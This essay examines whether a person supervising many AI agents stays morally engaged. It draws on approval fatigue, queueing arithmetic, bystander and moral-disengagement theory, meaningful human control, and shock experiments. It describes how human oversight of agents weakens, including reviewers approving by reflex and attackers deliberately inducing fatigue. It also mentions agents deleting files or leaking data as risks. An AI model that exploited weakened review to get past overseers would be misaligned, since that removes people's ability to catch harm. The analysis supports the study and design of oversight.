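# Moral Engagement When One Person Oversees Many Autonomous Agents

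## What moral oversight of many agents asks of a person

In human oversight of an autonomous system, a person monitors what the system does and can approve, correct or stop it. Armed forces rely on it for drones, public bodies for automated recommendations about people, and a growing number of companies for AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions to pursue a goal. One person may now oversee dozens of agents or vehicles at once, and the number they oversee is called their span of supervision. However large that number is, the supervisor is often the only human who has to approve anything. It is an open question whether someone in that position morally judges each act or only approves it as a formality.

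Oskar Groth, who develops Mac apps alone, has a job of this kind. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes an "orchestrator" agent for each project, which opens a separate thread for every bug, feature or piece of research. For a while, each thread had a coloured mark in its title: green when a proposed code change was ready for Groth's decision, yellow when the thread needed his input, and red when it was stuck. The sidebar was in effect a queue of approvals for one person. In two weeks the agents made more changes to one of the apps than Groth had made in five years, and he now calls himself the bottleneck.

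Larger firms have the same queue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from one employee's description of the job, and reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

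### The four parts of moral engagement

Most items in a queue like Groth's have little moral weight. A clumsy bug fix, for example, wrongs nobody. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can also delete files, carry out unauthorised financial transactions or make private data public. Whoever approves one of those steps has made a decision that affects other people.

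Moral engagement, as used here, has four parts: noticing that a decision can wrong or harm someone, weighing that wrong or harm, treating the decision as one's own, and being ready to refuse. An example helps to tell them apart. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research group leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students and journalists, who have different claims to confidentiality. Suppose the agent drafts a reply to a journalist that mentions in passing why a student left the project.

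She notices if she sees that the sentence could wrong the student. An observer can test for this by placing a known bad item among ordinary ones and seeing whether the reviewer catches it (a seeded test). This measures detection, which is narrower than moral noticing. Someone may stop a command because it looks technically dangerous and never think of the people whose data it would destroy. Agents may give the reviewer little help in noticing. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents' requests to those of children, where the one who wants a juice box opened voices "the same level of concern" as the one who is bleeding. If every request arrives with equal urgency, the reviewer has to judge for herself which ones matter most.

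A person's reasons show whether she has weighed the competing moral considerations. The group leader might weigh the student's privacy against the journalist's fair interest in why the project changed, and a researcher could ask her to write down her reasons before she learns how things turned out. If she is weighing the considerations, her reasons should change when the facts of the case change. Reasons given only afterwards are weak evidence, since people can come up with a good justification for a click they barely remember.

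A supervisor owns the decision if she regards the email, once sent, as something she did. Researchers usually assess this by asking people, through ratings and interviews, how responsible they feel. Feeling responsible is different from being blamed. A supervisor may know that her name is on the approval and still experience the act as the machine's. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that users of agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who are formally accountable but better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

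Refusals are evidence that a person is ready to refuse, but only when she had a moral reason to do so. A reviewer who rejects an agent's draft because the prose is ugly is exercising taste. A refusal is stronger evidence when it has consequences for her, such as a missed deadline or an argument with a manager. Such a refusal also requires that she have the authority to say no.

A person can notice a wrong and approve it anyway, or refuse out of habit without weighing anything, so a study that measures one of these four parts has not measured the others.

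### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a system may not act until a person approves. Gölles (2026) describes a clear example in *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, in which nine agents prepare meetings, draft quotes and watch over existing customers, but nothing leaves the business without going through him. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea partly to aviation, where the human's role is to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where it is to authorise consequential acts.

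When a human is "on the loop", the system acts unless a person steps in. Many coding agents are moving toward this arrangement. In August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped asking for approval of each action by default on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent asks the user only in some of the cases where the check has blocked it.

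Having a human in the loop differs morally from having one on the loop because of what happens when the supervisor does nothing. In the loop, an act can't go ahead without her approval, so refusal is the easy default and every approval is an action that leaves a record. On the loop, the act goes ahead unless she intervenes, so to refuse she has to interrupt a running process on her own initiative and in time. The record is also less informative, because a supervisor who watched closely and saw no reason to step in leaves the same trace as one who wasn't watching.

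Both arrangements assume that a person can identify moments to intervene. Baum and colleagues argue that agents strain this assumption because they take many very small actions, whose individual stakes may be low but whose combined consequences are severe. A month of emails from the group leader's agent could amount to neglect of her students even if no single email were objectionable. Reviewing every email would catch more but defeat the purpose of having the agent. Baum and colleagues propose adding control before the agent acts, through rules and conditions for calling in a person.

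### Careful approval and ritual approval

Ritual approval is approval that a person formally gives but would have given whatever the item contained, whereas careful approval depends on the content. This distinction has the same form as a condition that Baum and colleagues take from the philosophy of human control over machines, where a system "tracks" a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. By this test, few real reviewers would give only ritual approval. Someone who approves a hundred file edits with little scrutiny might still stop at a command to wipe a disk, yet miss the sentence about the student.

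The best-known cause of ritual approval is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as when people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both named it as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to induce it deliberately.

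A high approval rate is not enough to diagnose ritual approval. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts (requests by the agent for a person's approval before it takes an action). Anthropic reads this as a sign that many users click by reflex, while granting that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It has better evidence of reflexive approval from tests.

A made-up case shows why. Two reviewers each see the same 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. The first refuses nine of the harmful requests, along with 20 harmless ones out of caution. The second refuses no harmful requests but turns down 29 harmless ones because the agent's method looked untidy. Both approve 97.1% of requests, but only the first prevents any harm.

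If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses, the approval rate is (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *d*). Raising *d* from zero to one lowers the approval rate by only *b*. When harmful requests are rare, ordinary fussiness about harmless ones will lower it much more.

Review time is a somewhat better clue. If a reviewer spends less and less time per item while the approval rate stays flat, they may be paying less attention, or they may be getting better at the job, as a radiologist does with normal scans. Seeded tests can distinguish the two, because a skilled reviewer still catches the planted bad item when working quickly.

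### The arithmetic of attention

Even a conscientious reviewer has only so many seconds in an hour. Suppose each of *N* agents asks for approval *r* times an hour, and careful review of one request takes *t* seconds. The share of the reviewer's time that the agents use is

*N* × *r* × *t* / 3600.

If each agent sends 6 requests an hour (*r* = 6) and each request takes 60 seconds to review (*t* = 60), ten agents fill the reviewer's hour exactly. Forty agents send 240 requests an hour, which leaves 15 seconds for each if the reviewer never pauses. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

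The formula understates the reviewer's workload, partly because it leaves out the time needed to switch from one agent's problem to another's. If reorientation adds 15 seconds per request, the same ten agents need 75 minutes of the reviewer's time every hour. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, describes the strain of holding several problems in mind at once, and cites the developer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel leaves a person worn out by 11 a.m.

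The calculation also assumes that requests arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and review times vary, the average wait before review in the simplest queueing model is four minutes with eight agents and nine minutes with nine. With ten agents, the queue grows without limit. A reviewer feels pressure to hurry well before reviews fill the hour, particularly where people see idle agents as waste.

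The size of *t* also matters. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and auditing them meant reading a log of 7,230 words, which takes about 29 minutes at 250 words a minute. Hochstein, using the figures from Anthropic's study and the same reading speed, reports that one person would need 12 hours to read a week of agent output in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 424 in engineering and research, where even reading around the clock would cover only 168 hours a week. These are upper bounds, because approval does not require reading everything, but they suggest that 60 seconds will often allow a look at the agent's summary and little more.

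The reviewer has to cut either *t* or *r*, and *t* is easier to cut. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a budget and compares two designs, one in which a reviewer is asked for approval five times and one in which a reviewer must approve every routine action. By the three-hundredth approval, the second reviewer is primed to keep clicking and lets a malicious request through, so the design with more oversight has the worse outcome. This result comes from modelling rather than tests on people, but the mechanism is plausible. More agents may also raise *r*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that activity compounds with the number of agents, and uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which people can no longer keep up. Saturation can occur long before any visible failure.

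### Time, knowledge and the felt link

The arithmetic covers only time per decision. Adding agents also changes how much the supervisor knows about each case and how strongly they feel a link between their choice and its result.

A person with plenty of time to review an agent's work may still not know how the agent did it. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and the answer happened to fall within tolerance. A reviewer who had all afternoon but only the output file would have approved it. The team found the fault when they looked at how the agent had reached the number.

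How much a supervisor knows about each request also depends on how many agents the requests come from. One agent that asks 240 times an hour takes as much of her time as forty agents that ask six times each, but what she learns from the single agent's last request helps her with the next. With forty agents, she keeps joining a different situation partway through, involving different people.

A supervisor with enough time and knowledge can still come to feel less morally connected to what the agents do. In diffusion of responsibility, a person feels less responsible when others, or machines, share in the act. Moral distance is physical, sensory or procedural separation that makes the victim of a harm less vivid to the person who decides. A supervisor who still feels the connection may suffer moral injury, which is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, allowing or witnessing something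 that violates one's moral beliefs.

The remedies therefore differ. Fewer requests would help a supervisor who is short of time, but not one who sees every outcome as the machine's doing. Most studies test only one of the three. Trials that add vehicles to an operator's screen tend to record speed and errors, while experiments on how responsible people feel tend to give each participant a single machine. Few studies vary the number of agents and also measure moral judgement.

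## Why theory expects responsibility to weaken, and why it may not

The best-known theories of how responsibility weakens are decades old and concern bystanders, government officials and people who take part in atrocities. None was written about a person who oversees fifty agents. To predict whether her responsibility will weaken, we have to identify the cause a theory proposes and then ask whether adding agents strengthens that cause.

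### Other people

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students at New York University to discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other speakers were on tape, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. Some students believed only they could hear it, while others believed one or four more people were listening. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes into the seizure. That share fell to 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four.

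Darley and Latané had predicted this. When several people could help, they share the duty to help and the blame if nobody does. A person who can't see what the others are doing may also assume that one of them has already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many showed signs of nervousness, such as trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right.

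The students' own accounts explain little, because those in the larger groups knew that other people were listening but felt that this had not affected what they did. The experiment demonstrates a change in behaviour, which Darley and Latané explain by a weaker sense of responsibility that they did not measure directly. Studies that ask overseers how responsible they feel may likewise miss influences that the overseers do not recognise.

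In Darley and Latané's theory, the presence of other people who could act weakens responsibility. A sole supervisor has no such people around her, whether she oversees one agent or fifty. When there is only one bystander, they write, any pressure to intervene "focuses uniquely on him". Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect that more agents will dilute a sole supervisor's sense of responsibility, and some reason to prefer her to a committee.

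Their figures support that preference. If each of *n* bystanders has a probability *P* of helping by a given time, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*.

The chance that at least one bystander had responded by the time the voice cut out comes to 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. The victim was no better off with five listeners than with one. Two of the three groups had only 13 students, so the close match is partly luck. Still, an organisation that adds a second and third approver to a queue shouldn't assume that they provide more protection.

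In practice, even when one person supervises the agents, someone else built them, another person wrote their instructions, and a manager decided how many she would oversee. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe responsibility to any of them. Diffusion of responsibility concerns who feels responsible, whereas the problem of many hands is primarily about who *is* responsible. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) connects the two, observing that when many people contributed to a harm, those who bear some responsibility for it are less likely to see that they do.

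Adding agents does not necessarily increase the number of people involved. Fifty copies of one agent, from one supplier and with one set of instructions, involve the same few people as a single copy, while fifty agents configured separately by fifty teams involve many more. Even an operator with only one drone may be at the end of a long chain of people. van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, cite an analysis that divides the path to a lethal strike into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war.

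Thompson argues that individuals can remain responsible for an outcome even when many hands contribute to it. In his view, a person is responsible insofar as her acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and she did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. He reads the excuse of ignorance narrowly. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen a subordinate's particular act, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

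This matters a good deal when one person supervises many agents. Suppose forty agents together send a supervisor 240 requests an hour, and one in a thousand is harmful. She will receive about two harmful requests in an eight-hour day. Both she and whoever assigned her the agents can know this in advance, even though she can't know which requests will be harmful.

### The machine as a partner

A supervisor might feel that she shares the job with an agent, as she would with another bystander. Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, argues that AI systems can't be morally responsible, since they have no intentions and can't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. A supervisor who agrees has nobody to share the blame with, but she may still assume that something has already dealt with the problem. That will often be true where an automated check screens actions before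 she sees them, as in Claude Code. This assumption only requires her to believe that the machine is competent, so agents with a good record should weaken her vigilance more than agents with a bad one.

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) offers a broader theory, in which people ordinarily refrain from harming others because they would condemn themselves for it. Moral disengagement switches off this self-condemnation. People can disengage by redescribing the act as worthy, giving it a harmless name, playing down their own part in it, ignoring its consequences, or seeing the victims as less than human or as deserving what they get.

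In a review queue, a request to "clean up stale records" is easier to approve than a request to delete people's files, and a reviewer with fifteen seconds may read only the harmless name.

Bandura's idea that people play down their own part is harder to apply to supervising agents. His main example is displacement of responsibility, in which people attribute what they do to an authority that gave the order. But agents don't give their supervisor orders, and if anything she has authority over them. His remark about intermediaries fits better. He says disengagement comes most easily to them because they neither make the decision nor carry it out and face the harm. A supervisor who approves an action that an agent proposed and will carry out can easily see herself as an intermediary, even if her job description says otherwise.

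Bandura's account of divided labour more clearly predicts that moral engagement will weaken as one person oversees more agents. He argues that once people have split an activity into routine parts, they stop attending to the morality of the whole and concentrate on doing their own part efficiently. A supervisor with one agent can follow a job from beginning to end, but with fifty she sees only the points at which a job needs approval, and her task becomes keeping the queue of approvals short.

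She may do that task conscientiously. Bandura separates a person's duty to her superiors from her accountability for the effects of what she does, and he thinks the most effective functionaries in a harmful system have a strong sense of duty but feel no accountability. So a supervisor may answer every request promptly, and sincerely tell an interviewer that she takes the job seriously, without feeling accountable for any of the outcomes.

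### A long run of decisions

Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped the legs of condemned prisoners to the chair in a gas chamber. He took part in 126 executions. Early on, he thought about it after he got home, but in the end "it was just another job". Bandura calls this gradual disengagement. People begin with acts that cause them some discomfort, and each repetition weakens their self-reproach a little more.

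If repetition matters, so does the number of agents a person supervises, because it determines how quickly decisions accumulate. At six requests per agent per hour, a person who supervises one agent takes 21 hours to make 126 decisions. With fifty agents, she makes that many in about 25 minutes.

The comparison has a serious weakness. The guard knew every time that a man was about to die, but a reviewer of agent requests knows that nearly all of them are harmless, so she has little self-reproach to wear away. Repetition is more likely to wear down her attention. The two losses look alike from outside, but a reviewer whose attention has lapsed may be horrified to learn what she approved, while one whose conscience has dulled will not be. Shorter shifts might help with lapsed attention but do little for a dulled conscience.

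As Baum and colleagues warn, a long run of decisions can also hide a harm that no single decision contains. A supervisor who approves 400 trivial steps may not feel that she caused the damage they add up to. This is a kind of diffusion across one person's decisions rather than across several people, and the classic theories do not cover it. By Thompson's criteria she may well be responsible, because she approved every step and nobody forced her to, but she never had an occasion to notice the harm.

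### Moral distance

It is easier to harm people when their suffering is out of sight and when the act is far from its effects in space or time. Bandura cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority told people to give a stranger electric shocks and fewer obeyed as the victim's pain became more evident. He also cites evidence that even a strong sense of personal responsibility does little to restrain people who can't see the harm they do. So even if one overseer holds all the responsibility, it may do little to restrain her if her screen shows only a list of request titles.

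Distance tends to grow with span because the display shows less of each person. An operator with one drone may watch the same house for hours. Nobody can watch fifty video feeds, so the software has to summarise them, and the people on the ground become icons or lines of text. A designer could in principle reduce this distance, even in a queue from fifty agents. A request that named the student and quoted the sentence about her would bring her closer to the reviewer, but it would take longer to read.

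Some philosophers of technology conclude that distance can remove responsibility altogether. They discuss "cubicle warriors", soldiers who control armed robots from behind a screen, and base their argument on two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility. The control condition requires a person to act voluntarily and to control her actions and their results. The knowledge condition requires her to know what she is doing, or to be in a position where she ought to know.

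One argument is that screens reduce enemies to blips and make killing feel like a video game, so the soldier is not fully aware of the consequences and fails the knowledge condition for responsibility. As robots do more for themselves, the soldier's job shifts from controlling them to monitoring them, and the sense of control fades too. People who see little connection between what they do and the outcome are more likely to go along with harmful decisions. Three developments could make this worse: abstract images that spare operators stress, robots with built-in ethical rules that advise the operator when not to fire, and pressure to decide faster. On this argument, the robot eventually takes the decision in effect, and it would be unreasonable to hold the soldier responsible.

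A large span has the same effect, because a person overseeing fifty vehicles can do little except monitor them. But what soldiers feel is not enough to establish what they are responsible for. A soldier who feels as if he is playing a game still knows that he is firing missiles, and the knowledge condition also covers what he ought to know. If disengagement were an excuse, Bandura's functionaries would have the best excuse. Lack of real control is a much better excuse than disengagement. An operator who receives a completed assessment of the situation, can't check any of it and has seconds to respond has no good grounds for deciding either way.

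The psychological half of the argument is also open to doubt. It relies on a few striking quotations from pilots and on general research about disengagement. Drone crews have also reported distress at what they see on their screens.

### Meaningful human control, with one agent and with fifty

If lack of control is the better excuse, then what counts as control matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. A person may be able to influence part of a process, but not the part that matters morally. She may also have too little information, as when her job is to press a button whenever a light goes on, be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or not understand what the system can do.

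They build on a theory of "guidance control" by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people can be responsible for actions that have causes outside them, provided that they govern those actions by reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to actions that people perform through machines, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
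- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, someone who understands the system and can answer for its effects.

The research group leader from the previous section can meet both conditions when she oversees only her email agent. The agent tracks her reasons if it would leave out the sentence about the student once it had evidence that the student wanted privacy. When it gets this wrong, she finds out because she knows the people involved, and she can correct it. Tracing is also simple, because she set the agent up, has learned where it tends to fail, and can answer to the student.

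Now suppose that the university puts her in charge of fifty such agents, one for each research group. Tracking depends on how the agents behave, not on her attention, so fifty agents that respond well to the right reasons can satisfy the condition as easily as one. But the relevant reasons now differ from group to group. One group holds patients' data, another has promised a company secrecy, and she doesn't know most of the people who write in. The agents may follow her instructions and still miss the reasons that matter. She is also less likely to notice their mistakes, because the mistakes now involve strangers.

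The tracing condition is easy to satisfy formally, since the group leader's name is on every approval. The harder part is understanding the agents, which depends more on how many *kinds* there are than on how many agents there are. What she learns from one failure applies to all fifty if they are copies, but if they differ, she may understand none of them well. The condition also requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so an engineer at the supplier could satisfy it while the group leader approves everything in her queue without reading it.

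Tracking and tracing are requirements for the whole system of people and machines, so fifty agents could be under meaningful human control in this sense while their supervisor approves their work only as a formality. The two requirements help determine whether someone can be held responsible, but not whether the person who approves each item is morally engaged.

van Diggelen and colleagues, who work on military systems, come closer to that question. In their account, humans must make all the moral decisions and must have enough time and awareness of the situation to do so. A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made, as a guided torpedo does. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship is a harder case, and they admit that there is no clear boundary.

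They also distinguish control before a moral problem arises from control when it arises. Deciding early leaves more time to deliberate but less information about the case, and deciding late reverses this. A supervisor with one agent can do a fair amount of both. As agents multiply, she has less time per case and must exercise more of her control early, when she knows least about the individuals it will affect. This is the idea behind anticipatory oversight.

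### Blame without control

Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that people become scapegoats for a system's faults when it gives them a moral task without the time or information to do it. They take this point from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which introduced the term that Passi and Singh apply to users of agents. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it.

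Elish's main historical case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. It later emerged that a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it.

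Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people with as much control or more received less of the blame. She sees the same pattern in newer systems. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person who faced possible criminal charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency.

Neither of these cases involves a large span of supervision, and a handful of accidents can't establish how often blame is misplaced. They do suggest why blame and felt responsibility can differ. People tend to blame whoever was closest to the act and left a trace. Felt responsibility depends, if Bandura is right, on whether a person sees the harm and sees herself as its cause. A supervisor of fifty agents might approve 300 actions an hour and not see the harm in any of them. If one of those actions ruins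 somebody, the log will show that she approved it but not that she had only twelve seconds to decide.

The prospect of blame may help keep a supervisor engaged. Darley and Latané expected a lone bystander to act partly because the blame would not be divided. But fear of blame directs attention to whatever investigators are likely to check. A supervisor who rejects anything that could embarrass her is protecting herself, and she may allow harm that nobody will trace to her. Blame also can't make up for a lack of time. If she can't review 300 requests an hour, threatening her will make her refuse requests at random or resign.

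### Commanders and joint responsibility

Military commanders have long answered for far more than fifty subordinates, which suggests that one person can remain responsible for a large number of others. Thompson is sceptical about how much taking responsibility involves in politics. He writes that a leader who "takes responsibility" for a failure of government typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often ends early. He calls this a "familiar ritual". It resembles ritual approval, except that the formality comes after the act.

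Even commanders who take the duty seriously have help that a supervisor of agents lacks. Miller stresses that a superior's authority does not necessarily cancel the responsibility of subordinates. In his account of a drone crew, the analyst has to judge the target independently, and the operator ought not to fire if the strike would be unlawful. A commander of a hundred soldiers therefore has a hundred other people who might notice that something is wrong and refuse to take part. A supervisor of a hundred agents may have good automated checks, but on Miller's view these can only follow stand-ins for moral principles, such as a rule about uniforms or weapons. She therefore has to notice by herself the moral problems that soldiers might have caught.

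Miller's solution is to treat responsibility as joint. Suppose a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each acts to bring about a shared end, so each is responsible for their own contribution and, together with the others, for the man's death. Joint responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If Miller is right, the students in Darley and Latané's larger groups had as much of a duty to help as those in the smaller groups, even if they felt it less.

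He adds that institutions can create responsibilities by designing roles. If nobody is clearly answerable for what an autonomous weapon does, an armed force can assign analysts, operators and commanders duties that close the gap. Agents can't be partners in this because they can't hold a shared end in the required sense, so any responsibility for fifty agents has to be divided or shared among humans.

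Miller's discussion of weapons with a human on the loop is the part of his argument most relevant to span. He ordinarily requires that people have enough time and information to judge, for each target, whether to override the weapon. He makes an exception for an attack by so many aircraft that no human could respond to them one by one. In that case, he argues, it can be enough for the operator to judge whether to let the weapon start and to remain able to stop it, without making a separate judgement about each attacker.

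This seriously challenges the idea that a good supervisor must weigh every item, and it seems right for some queues. A developer who decides that an agent may reformat 500 files needn't consider each file separately. But the exception depends on the items being morally alike, as the attackers are in Miller's example, where no civilians are present. Applications for welfare payments are different, because each applicant has her own claim to a fair decision, and a single judgement about the whole batch would ignore those claims. The emails of fifty research groups are somewhere in between, and someone would have to sort them before knowing which could be approved together.

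Miller's account also concerns what people owe, and putting a duty in someone's job description does not make them feel it. Thompson also hopes that better-designed roles can help, but he worries about holding only the organisation responsible, because then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. After a failure, he would have investigators identify individual mistakes as well as structural defects, and then appoint particular people to monitor and correct the structure. He concedes the irony that this involves more people. For a queue of agents, one such person would be responsible for how many agents each supervisor gets.

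## Experiments on causing harm through another agent

Bandura's claim that intermediaries disengage most easily can be tested in experiments. Researchers can let people hurt someone, cheat or kill an insect, and see whether they behave or feel differently when somebody or something else carries out the act. Participants who act through another agent are in roughly the position of a supervisor whose agents carry out her decisions. Researchers have recorded what participants did, how responsible they said they felt, how their brains responded to the harm, and how long they judged intervals of less than a second to be.

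### Measuring authorship in milliseconds

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Many researchers measure it indirectly instead of asking participants about it, because people tend to overestimate their own part in events and usually know what answer a decent person would give. The indirect measure uses an effect called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and estimates the delay between them. People judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when magnetic stimulation of the brain makes the finger move, so researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

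Binding, which is measured in milliseconds, is very indirect evidence of how someone feels about hurting a person. *Social Agency as a continuum* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the *feeling* of agency, a low-level product of movement and sensation, from the *judgement* of agency, which people reach by reflecting. Researchers use binding to assess the feeling and questionnaires to assess the judgement. Some studies find a weak correlation between the two, and others find none. When the two measures disagree, it is unclear which should count for more.

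Researchers also can't tell from an estimate of the whole delay whether the key press seemed later or the tone seemed earlier, and these two shifts may have different causes. An older method, in which people read the time of each event from a moving clock hand, can separate them, but nobody can watch a clock hand and another person at once. Roselli et al. (2026) found similar binding for people's own actions and others' actions, although brain recordings suggested partly different mechanisms. A short estimate therefore doesn't prove that someone feels she did the thing herself. At best, binding is relevant to one of the four parts of moral engagement, treating the decision as one's own.

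### Ordering a shock and giving one

For *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) recruited 36 women in groups of three. Each woman took a turn as victim, executor and commander. The victim had electrodes on her hand. The executor sat opposite her at a keyboard, with one key that delivered a real, painful shock and another that did not. The commander was nearby. Beforehand, the researchers raised the current for each woman until she reported distinct pain, while the other two watched.

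Everyone began with €20. In one block of 60 rounds, the executor chose whether to give a shock and earned €0.05 each time she did, while the commander watched. In the other block, the commander chose whether to give a shock, the executor had to obey, and each shock earned both women €0.05. After every round, both estimated the delay between the executor's key press and a tone. If there was a shock, it came at the same moment as the tone. At the end, they rated how responsible they had felt.

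| Role | Shocks out of 60 | Felt responsibility | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor choosing freely | 29.23 | 89% | 437 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 31.57 | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Executor obeying orders | – | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander only watching | – | – | 475 ms |

The 35 women in the final analysis ordered about two more shocks out of 60 as commanders than they gave as free executors. The difference was worth 12 cents and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.044). Individuals differed far more from one another, giving anywhere from one shock to all 60 as free executors.

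The time estimates suggest that neither woman felt much agency over the shock when one ordered the other to deliver it. Executors' estimates rose by 50 milliseconds when they had to obey, as in an earlier study where an experimenter gave the orders. Commanders did not gain the sense of agency that executors lost. Their estimates were almost identical whether they gave the orders or only watched, and a Bayesian test favoured there being no difference.

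Yet the commanders still reported high responsibility, at a level not reliably different from that of free executors. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders know they *should* feel responsible and say they do, whether or not they feel it. If so, a supervisor who says she takes full responsibility for her agents may be reporting a rule she accepts more than a feeling she has.

The commander's lack of movement could also explain this result. She was estimating the delay between another woman's key press and a tone, and the sense of agency depends partly on signals from one's own movements. In a second experiment, with 31 women after exclusions, the commander therefore had her own keyboard. Her key press put an order on the executor's screen, and she estimated the delay between her press and the tone. Her estimates still did not differ between orders that the executor had to obey, orders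 that the computer scrambled at random, and orders that the executor was free to ignore.

Her ratings of responsibility did differ, at 90%, 64% and 42% respectively. This makes sense because she had less influence in each successive case, and it is some evidence against the idea that commanders just say what others expect of them. The time estimates are also harder to interpret than in the first experiment, because the commander's delay included the executor's reaction time. This made the delay longer and more variable, so the researchers could not compare commanders with executors directly.

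The second experiment also reversed the result for shocks. Women gave 36.26 shocks as free executors and ordered 31.32 as commanders. The commanders' figure had barely changed from the first experiment, while the executors' had risen by seven. Caspar and colleagues suggest that executors gave more shocks because they could hide behind the commander. In the first experiment, the victim could see who had decided. In the second, the commander sent an order even when the executor was free to ignore it, so the victim couldn't tell which of them had chosen the shock. This is a plausible guess, but the experiment was not designed to test it. If it is correct, whether the victim can trace a decision may matter more than whether the decider carries it out herself.

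The two experiments together don't support the simple claim that people do more harm when someone else carries it out. Caspar and colleagues cite older evidence that looks stronger, a variation on Milgram's experiment in which participants watched another person administer the shocks and obedience rose from 65% to 92.5%. But Milgram's participants were under pressure from an authority. Having someone else cause the harm may make it easier to obey a harmful order without making people crueller when they choose freely. Supervisors of agents also rarely swap places with the people their decisions affect, while the women in the 2018 experiments knew that they would each be commander, executor and victim. This may have spread the responsibility or made the shocks seem like a fair exchange.

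### When a robot carries out the order

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had a machine carry out some of the orders. In each pair of participants, one gave orders and the other received shocks. As commanders, participants decided in each round whether to order a shock, and either a person or a simple robot that looked nothing like a human pressed the button. As intermediaries, they passed on an experimenter's orders to a human executor. In both roles, they watched live video of the victim's hand, which twitched with each shock, and again earned €0.05 per shock.

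Commanders ordered about the same number of shocks whether a human or a robot pressed the button. In the first study, which used a brain scanner, 38 people ordered an average of 24.34 shocks out of 60 through a human and 24.13 through the robot. In the second, which recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), 48 people ordered 22.46 and 22.56 respectively. Intermediaries felt much less responsible than commanders, at 56% against about 81% in the scanner study. Even so, ten intermediaries in each study refused at least some orders to shock and told the executor not to deliver one, although Bandura expects disengagement to be easiest in their position.

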